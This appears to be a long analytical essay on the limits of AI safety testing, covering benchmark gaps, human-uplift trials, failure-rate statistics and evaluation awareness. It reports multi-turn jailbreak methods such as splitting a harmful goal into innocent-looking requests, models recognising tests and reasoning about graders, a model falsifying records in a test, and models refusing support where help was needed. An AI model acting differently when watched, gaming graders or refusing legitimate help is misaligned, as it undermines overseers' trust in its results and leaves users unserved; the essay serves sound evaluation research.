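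Those zeros are less alarming than they sound, because they show only that outsiders could not check for loss of control with these six benchmarks, not that developers fail to test for it. Well over half the questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that was not designed to detect an escaping model. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which developers often use as a stand-in for the ability to do AI research. They also did not count the in-house tests of sandbox escape and research automation that the system cards describe. They conclude that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own, which seems right.

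Many public tests also go unused. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count by Röttger and colleagues of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers and others had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models by March 2024. In response, Kaiyom and colleagues ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models. This made the results comparable, but the benchmarks covered only six kinds of risk, including violence, fraud and harassment.

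*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh et al., 2024), a broader review of more than 200 safety evaluations, had similar findings. It found few tests for images, audio or video, and none for several known risks. Most of the tests evaluated the model by itself, not in the setting where people would use it.

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) offers an explanation. Apollo, which builds safety tests, talked to developers, government institutes and academics, and reported a shared belief that existing tests could only spot-check a given area of risk. Apollo did not survey them systematically and has an interest in more funding for tests, but the reasons it gives are plausible. A small research team can spend several months building one good suite of tests, and running it may take only about a tenth of the total effort. More capable models also need more tests, and harder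 ones, because they can do more things.

AI systems have since taken over some of the labour, as in Anthropic's automated audits. This makes it easier to produce many more scenarios about hazards already on the list, but does less to help add new ones.

### From the model's answer to its effect on society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes evaluating AI at three levels: what the model produces, what happens when people use it, and how its use affects society. The invented fraud test covers only the first level.

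To study human interaction, evaluators would test whether a would-be fraudster gets more passwords with the model than without it. They might also check whether staff who use the model become better or worse at spotting fake emails. To study effects on society, they would examine what happens when every fraudster has such a model. Employees might stop trusting genuine messages from payroll, and companies might have to spend more on security. The model could pass the fraud section with a score of 99.2% and still have any of these effects, because a fraudster only needs it to comply occasionally.

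Most tests examine a model's output. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites a finding that 83% of evaluations of AI agents deal with technical matters rather than the people involved. When evaluators do include people, they mostly use them as judges. For one Google model, for example, experts assessed the answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts could judge whether an answer was accurate, but the exercise did not show what a person could have done with it.

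Some developers are trying to fill the gap. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* accompanies a $5 million grant programme for independent research on how AI affects its users' wellbeing. It asks researchers to measure both harmful answers and excessive refusals. Effects on society are harder to test in advance because the public is not yet using the product. A developer can run simulations or study earlier models, but much of the evidence has to come after release.

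### Refusal rates and longer conversations

A test may cover a harm but measure the wrong behavior. In its November 2026 recommendations, Anthropic suggests that a safety evaluation should measure whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. A refusal rate often doesn't show this. Ryan gives the company's example of conversations about suicide. A model that refused to discuss the subject would score very well on a test that rewarded refusals, but it would leave a person in crisis without support or a route to human help. Anthropic also thinks a flat refusal is rarely the best response in biology and cybersecurity. It wants models to help with legitimate work while withholding the operational details that would make an attack easier.

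This makes tests harder to write. A program can often recognise a refusal, but deciding whether an answer would help a suicidal person requires clinical knowledge. Anthropic therefore recommends that measurement specialists and subject experts design tests together.

Anthropic also warns that single-prompt tests miss gradual escalation, since a model that handles the first message well may handle the fifth badly. This warning applies more to public benchmarks and any headline score based on single prompts than to Anthropic's own battery, which already includes whole conversations.

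The length of a conversation can greatly affect how well a model resists attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models for the technology company Cisco and found that the models ranked differently under single-turn attacks, which use one prompt, than under multi-turn attacks, which continue over several. According to Cisco, the success rates of the two kinds of attack differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, 34.05% of single-turn attacks succeeded but only 7.89% of multi-turn attacks did, the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models. Gemini 3 Pro looked strong against single-turn attacks but was substantially weaker against multi-turn ones.

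Cisco sells security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but the result for Nova would add little to a sales pitch. Single-turn tests overstated some models' security more than others', so a buyer who chose by those scores might pick the wrong model.

The other study, described in Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, tested agents with STING, a system built by researchers at the Swiss university EPFL. STING breaks a harmful goal into a series of innocent-looking requests, using an automated attacker that plans the steps and adapts them as the conversation goes on. Across 176 harmful tasks, this method consistently worked better than a single request, and some models completed about twice as many of the tasks.

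The researchers also tested seven languages and found very similar rates in all of them. They had expected differences because earlier work had found that translating a prompt into a less widely used language could bypass a model's safeguards. Given the similar rates, evaluators who can add only a few conditions might do better to lengthen the conversations than to translate them, at least for agents.

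### Answer formats and scaffolds

Gringras studied two conditions of use, the format of the questions and the software around the model. Many safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, but people usually ask chatbots open-ended ones. The benchmarks also tend to test a "bare" model, which receives a prompt and returns an answer. Companies, though, often put the model inside a scaffold, software that lets it work in several steps, use tools or divide a job between copies of itself.

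To test the effect of format, Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without a list of possible answers. The table shows how the average score changed when the models had to answer in their own words. MMLU and the factual recall test were controls and do not measure safety.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The model does not just agree with the user | +19.6 |
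| BBQ | The model avoids social bias | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | The model knows the facts | −1.0 (not statistically significant) |
| MMLU | The model has good general knowledge | −9.2 |

The fall on MMLU without the list of options is unsurprising, since the list lets a model rule out wrong answers. On sycophancy and bias, the models looked safer without the list. One reason could be that a model choosing between fixed answers cannot qualify its answer. But part of the difference may come from the graders, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open ones. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a fact about the measurement, not about how safe the models are.

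The main experiment concerned scaffolds. Gringras registered the plan in advance and collected 60,112 scored answers from six leading models on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which several instances of the model contribute
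- map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate workers and combines their answers

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra bad answer in every 14. Gringras traced much of this drop to how map-reduce divided up the questions. It usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing a question to the workers, which answered as though it were open-ended. A final step then had to convert their answers into one of the original options. The scaffold had therefore partly changed the test, and someone who saw only the final scores could easily mistake the effect for a decline in the models' safety.

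The effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with map-reduce, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. A company that built a product on either model could not have predicted the effect from the average or from the other model's result.

Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single overall safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to justify basing a release decision on one combined score, but it does not prove that such a score would be useless.

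The study has its own weaknesses. Opus 4.6 was both the main model used to build the testing software and one of the models tested. The map-reduce result held up when Gringras left Opus out, but he wants an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model. The tests also covered fairly ordinary faults, and tests for scheming or weapons development may not respond to format in the same way. This is worth checking, because a shift of even five points could move a model across a threshold.

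### Testing a person and a model together

A dangerous answer matters mainly because of what somebody can do with it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to measure harmful capability uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what ordinary tools already provide. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, usually stops once the output appears, so the testers don't learn whether a user could have acted on it or found the same thing with a search engine.

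Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three groups. People in one group do a task with a search engine and other common tools, but no AI. The model does the same task alone. People in the remaining group use the model. If H is the average performance of people alone and HAI is the performance of people with the model, the uplift ratio is

U = HAI / H

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. The researchers also define a synergy ratio, which compares the combination with whichever does better alone:

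S = HAI / max(H, AI)

In the payroll example, volunteers might write emails to test accounts that belong to consenting staff. Suppose that volunteers working alone get passwords from 4% of the accounts, the model alone gets them from 10%, and volunteers with the model get them from 12%. The uplift ratio is 3 because the model triples the volunteers' success rate. The synergy ratio is only 1.2 because the model alone does almost as well as volunteers with the model. The developer should therefore probably worry about automated fraud as well as human fraudsters who use the model.

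A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% also gives an uplift of 3, although the harm might be much smaller. If nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but in a small trial the zero could easily be luck. Ten people who each had a 5% chance of success would all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

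For that reason, the researchers ask for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, such as a ratio of 5. They criticise existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Anthropic's later exercise with Mythos 5.2 was also fairly small, and graders estimated the time saved, which is weaker evidence than results from a group that tried to do the work without the model.

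A large human trial can take months, but developers now release models every few weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and reserving human trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. This would save a lot of time, but it would work least well for a model with an ability that earlier models lacked, and developers would most need a trial for such a model.

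Human trials also rely on proxies, so Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to show that performance on a safe task predicts performance on similar tasks before drawing conclusions about a dangerous one. This check is sensible, but evaluators must still assume that the prediction also holds for dangerous tasks.

### Is it enough to cover the gravest harms?

A developer could reply that a battery does not have to cover everything, because evaluators have limited time and missing a chance to prevent a pandemic is much worse than missing a case of flattery. A sycophantic model can also be withdrawn, as OpenAI began to do with GPT-4o within days, while a virus cannot. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took roughly this approach. It limited its commitments to large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars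 in damage, and left misinformation, bias and toxicity to other teams.

This is a good argument for testing the worst harms first and most thoroughly, but a weaker one for testing only those. It assumes that developers know which harms are the worst. They judge this mainly from the threat models that produced the hazard list, so a catastrophe they left out of those models would also be missing from their ranking.

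Relying on a battery also assumes that its tests for grave harms measure those harms. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The tests arguably missed physical obstacles to making a weapon, and Epoch thought that trials with physical work would probably be necessary to settle the question. It still considered Anthropic largely justified in adopting stricter safeguards as a precaution. A developer can therefore test extensively for a grave harm and still have to choose safeguards largely on the basis of whether the harm is plausible.

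Small harms may also add up. Suppose a model with 500 million weekly users leads one in 10,000 of them into a seriously bad decision each week. That would be 50,000 people a week, and a policy designed to catch a single devastating event might never detect them. The reply works only if somebody else is looking for such harms and has the authority to act. In the case of GPT-4o, some staff were concerned, but that was not enough.

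Mild and severe harms may be connected. Gringras cites research linking sycophancy to reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the signal used to train it. The same research links reward hacking to emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow fault leads it to misbehave much more widely. If those links hold in current models, a developer that dropped its sycophancy tests to focus on catastrophic harms could miss an early sign of them.

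## How much does a clean test result prove?

Suppose a developer picks 10,000 real conversations at random, has an unreleased model answer them, and finds no harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 20,000 would produce this result about 60% of the time. How much the result proves depends on the number of conversations, the quality of the grader, and how closely the sample resembles the conversations people have with the model after release.

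### The rule of three

Let p be the share of conversations in which the model fails. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean result unlikely, and the tester can reasonably rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

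Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The approximation is fairly good even for small samples. If none of 20 rats falls ill on a new food, the rule gives an upper bound of 15%, while the exact calculation gives 14%.

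With no failures in 10,000 test conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people have 100 million conversations a day with the released model, that could mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities*, credit Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with a classic discussion of the point that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

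We can also calculate an upper bound on the failure rate when a test has a few failures. In the invented fraud test, the model gave eight bad answers out of 1,000 and passed the 99% threshold. For eight failures the bound is about 14.4/n, or 1.4%, so the model's true failure rate could easily be above the 1% that the threshold allows.

Even a large test will usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095). If the model handles 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day. The developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

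*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this as a theorem: if a harm is rare enough compared with the number of trials evaluators can run, a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A test of 10,000 conversations would come back clean 99.9% of the time if the failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, and 100% of the time if it never occurred. The result is almost equally likely either way, so it barely helps the developer decide which is true. Evaluators can partly get around this by counting borderline answers as failures, because near misses may be common enough to measure.

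A small chance of success also matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If 1,000 attempts to make a model complete an attack all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 500 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies this kind of bound for the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a limited number of attempts.

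### Graders that miss failures

So far we have assumed that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, a clean result limits the rate of detected failures, s × p, to 3/n. The upper bound on the true rate p is then 3/(sn), so the bound doubles if the grader catches only half of all failures.

| Random conversations with no failure found | Upper bound with a perfect grader | Possible failures per 100 million conversations | The same, if the grader catches half |
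|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 | 600 |

This correction requires a value for s. Evaluators can estimate it by giving the grader answers that experts have already marked as failures, but most of those will be familiar kinds of failure. A grader might catch 90% of them and still miss every failure of a kind that its instructions don't cover. For that kind, s is zero, and a clean result puts no upper bound on how often it occurs. OpenAI could have run GPT-4o on a million conversations without finding any sycophancy if no grader was set up to detect it.

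Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) make much the same distinction in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had new models answer real past conversations. They argue that if the conversations are representative, coverage depends largely on having enough of them and an auditor sensitive enough to spot the misbehaviour. They set their threshold for detecting new misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at about 0.003%. At 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour just under that threshold could still occur nearly 3,000 times a day.

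### Why the rule fails for hand-picked prompts

The rule of three requires trials that are independent and drawn at random from the conversations the developer wants to know about. A fixed battery rarely meets either condition. The fraud test has 200 prompts and five answers to each. If all 1,000 answers had been safe, the rule would seem to give an upper bound of 0.3%, but a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If they were always alike, the test would amount to only 200 trials, and the bound would be 1.5%. Even then, the bound would apply only to prompts like those the designers write, and fraudsters may write different ones.

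Designers who pick test prompts by hand often choose difficult ones, which can make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use. But they may also leave out the conditions that cause the most trouble, such as very long conversations, which can make it look better.

Williams and colleagues checked how well one set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, predicted what happened after release. When the rate of some kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, scores on these prompts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The simulation with representative conversations was correct 92% of the time.

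A clean result also proves less when the developer has used the same test before. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that developers may already have calibrated a system to pass. A developer that finds 30 failures, trains the model until they disappear, and runs the same items again will get a clean result. Those items are no longer a random sample, because the developer has adjusted the model to them.

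Difficult prompts are still useful, because a failure on one is a real failure and evaluators will find certain faults much faster by looking where they expect them. Evaluators can also draw valid conclusions about ordinary use from an uneven sample if they know how uneven it is. If medical questions make up 1% of use and 10% of the test, they can count each medical failure as a tenth of a failure. But nobody knows how often users will send anything like an invented prompt, so evaluators have no correct weight to apply to it.

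### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet

Developers can often fix a failure once they know about it, so they may be more interested in the chance of meeting a new kind. A method for estimating that chance comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, worked on German naval codes during the Second World War. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

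chance that the next case is a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

It works because a transcript's kind of failure is missing from all the other transcripts only if that kind appears exactly once in the pile. The number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the number of transcripts, is therefore the share of transcripts that show a kind of failure found in none of the others.

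Suppose a developer reads 100,000 transcripts and finds 12 kinds of failure that each occur once, along with other kinds that occur more often. The estimated chance that a new conversation contains a kind of failure not seen in testing is 12/100,000, or 0.012%. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 12,000 conversations on the first day.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrowed the method from ecology, where it is used to estimate the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a species new to the survey. Böhme applied it to fuzzing, in which a program tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. Here a "species" might be a path that an input takes through the code. If a week of fuzzing finds no bug, the estimated chance that the next input will belong to a new species can serve as an upper limit on the chance that it will reveal a bug. Böhme fuzzed six security-critical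 programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had fairly low bias and high precision.

The method is harder to apply to AI models because the estimate depends on what counts as a kind of failure. Suppose the 100,000 transcripts contain 300 failures. The estimated chance of a new kind is 0.3% if every failure is treated as unique, but zero if they are all classed as "harmful answer". Ecologists also argue about species, but they share a classification.

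The estimate can also be imprecise when the chance is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee on how large its error can be. For 100,000 samples and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin is about 1.6 percentage points either way, more than 100 times the 0.012% in the example. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of kinds, so the actual error will usually be much smaller, but 0.012% is still best treated as approximate. If no kind occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, and the tester again needs something like the rule of three.

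Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the usual calculation overestimates the risk when discoveries come in groups. In their illustration, one unusual run of a program reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code, which raises the estimated probability of a discovery to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain something seen only once, which gives 3 runs out of 100, or 0.03. On real software, a tester who relied on the older estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping. The equivalent for AI transcripts is to count a conversation with ten new faults as one case.

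A search that learns causes the opposite error. Many modern fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators then substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who trusted them might stop testing when the campaign needed to run orders of magnitude longer. AI auditors that adapt their attacks to a model's last answer probably have the same problem. They may be excellent at finding faults, but the developer can't simply put their results into the Good-Turing formula.

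Deciding when to stop testing is another difficulty. A developer that re-estimates the chance of a new kind of failure after every batch, and stops as soon as the estimate looks low enough, will sometimes stop because of luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, designed a bound that stays valid however often the developer looks. In their method, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, session by session, that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to profit while the chance is above the limit. If the gambler turns the $1 into $20, the developer can stop testing, with at most a 5% risk of having stopped too early.

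Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 sessions in which people used AI coding agents. An AI judge described the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 kinds. At the start of testing, the next session had about a 15% chance of revealing a new kind. The researchers needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that this chance had fallen below 10%. When they used a cheaper grader and checked only some of its labels, they needed fewer trusted labels (896) but more sessions (8,943).

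A 10% chance of a new failure in each session is a very low standard for a finished product. A developer would need at least 30,000 sessions without a new failure to show, by the rule of three, that the chance is below 0.01%. The method also counts a misnamed file the same as a deleted database. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if an extremely unlikely failure could do unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures.

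Good-Turing reasoning can also help with coverage. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) estimate how much of a system's use will occur under conditions for which the developer has too little data. They apply this to sensing devices, but a chatbot developer could do something similar with languages or topics.

### Forecasting rare outputs from the worst prompts

A count of failures doesn't show how close the other answers came to failing. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for each prompt and track how it grows among the most dangerous prompts to predict failures that have not yet happened.

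Suppose, using invented figures, that the worst 1% of prompts each have at least a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst 0.1% each have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the worst 0.01% will each have at least a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst 0.001% at least about a 1 in 10 chance. A developer could then test 1,000 prompts, see no harmful answers, and still predict that 100,000 prompts would probably include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in ten.

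Jones and colleagues found that real models often follow a pattern of this kind, in which the negative logarithm of the chance shrinks as a power of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extended it to make their forecasts. To check the forecasts, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and mostly measured the chance that a Claude model would produce one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts did so 72% of the time.

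A smaller, more realistic test counted any answer containing a key piece of information. In this test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would produce such an answer in more than half of attempts. The method also gave useful forecasts of how often models would choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a rough warning of a failure is more useful to a developer than a clean score. However, the method has only been checked on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think it could extend to billions of queries, but that would mean trusting the line far beyond the range anyone has tested. They also assume that users will send the same sort of prompts as the testers, although an attacker will change tactics when one fails. The method cannot forecast a harm that nobody has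 listed, because a developer has to name the harmful output before measuring how likely each prompt is to produce it.

### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers who build software for aircraft and other critical systems met these limits long before AI developers did. Some of their systems had to average less than one failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that this requirement prompted their research on the subject. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than three centuries.

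In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not measure reliability at this level. They also found that models that extrapolate from the falling rate at which engineers find bugs did not remove the need for excessive testing. Having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one could cover for another, did not help either, because it relies on the versions failing independently, which is very hard to establish. A developer that uses several AI graders faces a similar problem, because models trained on similar data may overlook the same things.

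In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that the requirements for critical software were often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, described the reliability levels that anyone could justify scientifically as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such methods can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

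AI developers can run many test conversations at once, an advantage aircraft engineers lack. They can easily run 100,000, and if none fails, the upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate is useful for most harms. For the gravest harms, that bound is far too high. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations would happen about every ten days. To show that the rate was no higher than that, a developer would need 3 billion clean conversations, equal to a month of the model's traffic, and a grader that missed no failures. By then the developer might well have replaced the model and would have to repeat the test on the new one.

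### Why a failed attempt does not show that a capability is absent

Larger samples do even less to show that a model lacks a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, since a model that fails a task might succeed with better instructions, tools or further training.

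The main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. It exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A team working on Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Running the original test another 10,000 times would have measured the model's performance with the old scaffold more precisely, but would not have shown what it could do with the new one. The rule of three doesn't help because nobody can draw a random sample from all the methods that people might invent.

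Barnett and Thiergart accept that a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability can be evidence of safety when the worry is human misuse. Evaluators only need to find everything an attacker could get the model to do. They may have better access than the attacker, including versions without safety training and the ability to train the model on dangerous tasks. If skilled evaluators with those advantages try for months and fail, an amateur will probably fail too. The argument is weaker against a government with its own experts, and it largely fails if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can modify it as freely as the evaluators.

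It also fails for a model that acts on aims of its own, because such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out. Evaluators can bring out a hidden skill by training the model on a task, but they need examples of the task done well, and no such examples exist for abilities beyond those of any human.

Some developers leave a safety margin by testing for easier skills that should appear before the dangerous ones, and tightening their safeguards when a model acquires them. This is sensible, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that the gap may be smaller than expected, or that both sets of skills may arrive together. The size of the margin also depends partly on a guess about how much better other people will become at using the model. For GPT-4 Turbo, the margin would have had to allow for a jump from 5% to 71% with no change to the model.

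## Do models behave in tests as they do in use?

The rule of three assumes that a model answers a test prompt as it would answer the same prompt from a real user. That may be false if the model can recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 items in a test but recognises 98.9% of them as test items. Only about 110 items then show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use rises from 0.03% to 2.7% (3/110). This is the worst case, in which the model's behaviour on the recognised items provides no evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use. If recognising a test does not change the model's behaviour, the upper bound remains 0.03%.

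Fixed batteries are especially easy to recognise as tests because they repeat the same kinds of question in formats that users seldom choose. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". It recognised private tests about as easily as public ones, so keeping the questions secret does not hide that they are test questions.

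Publishing a test also risks contamination, in which test items and their answers end up in the web text that developers use to train models. A model may then score well because it has memorized the answers. MLCommons guards against this by hiding half of AILuminate's prompts. But models may also learn what tests generally look like from published tests and articles about them, and hiding some of the prompts does little to prevent that.

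*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), contains a probable example. In five alignment tests, OpenAI's model o3 mentioned "Redwood" in its reasoning more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, testing or alignment. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and o3 presumably learned the name from texts about the field.

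### Three measures of recognition

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in traditional tests and in real ChatGPT conversations in three ways. First, they had a separate copy of the model judge whether a complete transcript came from a test. Second, they searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, they looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Reasoning about whether hidden checks will run on its code counts as metagaming, even if the model never concludes that the task is a test.

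| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model says it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Many of the real conversations that the detector mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The detector missed almost none of the actual tests.

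The detector's score measures a capability, since the detector had the whole transcript and was asked directly, whereas a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether the task is real. The other two rows measure how often testing comes up unprompted, and they probably understate how often the model notices it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new language model, cautions that a model's silence about testing is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

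Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognizes a test, even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. But the classifier may have picked up only that exam questions and chat messages look different, so the result is weaker evidence of test recognition than it seems.

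In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

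Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and more recent tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. They also found two flaws in the earlier method. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, which they had chosen to suit GPT-4.1, but questions that work well for one model can do little better than chance with another. Scores also depended on which model wrote the transcript, which explained about 11% of their variation. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Because of these flaws, small differences between models in this kind of ranking mean little.

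### Why models reason about their graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a stretch of o3's training that came before any safety training and was meant only to improve its capabilities. During this stretch, the share of alignment-test answers in which o3 mentioned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Broader metagaming rose in capability tests too. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in tests where the length of o3's reasoning stayed about the same.

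Models plausibly learn metagaming during training, when a program or another model grades each attempt and attempts that anticipate the grader tend to earn more reward. If so, the habit will be hard to remove. A developer that penalises visible metagaming may get a model that still does it without writing it down.

In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of o3's answers late in capability training to 2.7% in the released version, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had only stopped writing down its metagaming. The same doubt applies to Apollo Research's finding, reported by Forkast, that GPT-5.6 Sol stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of its answers, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

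### Does recognition change conduct?

Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently in tests by changing what it believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports such an experiment on 20 models. When the prompt included one sentence announcing an alignment test, all 20 became less willing to start a war on the same strategic facts. For nine of them, civilian victims replaced the probability of success as the most important factor. Because the models were told they were being tested, which most tests leave them to infer, the experiment shows that this belief affects their behavior but not how often they form it on their own.

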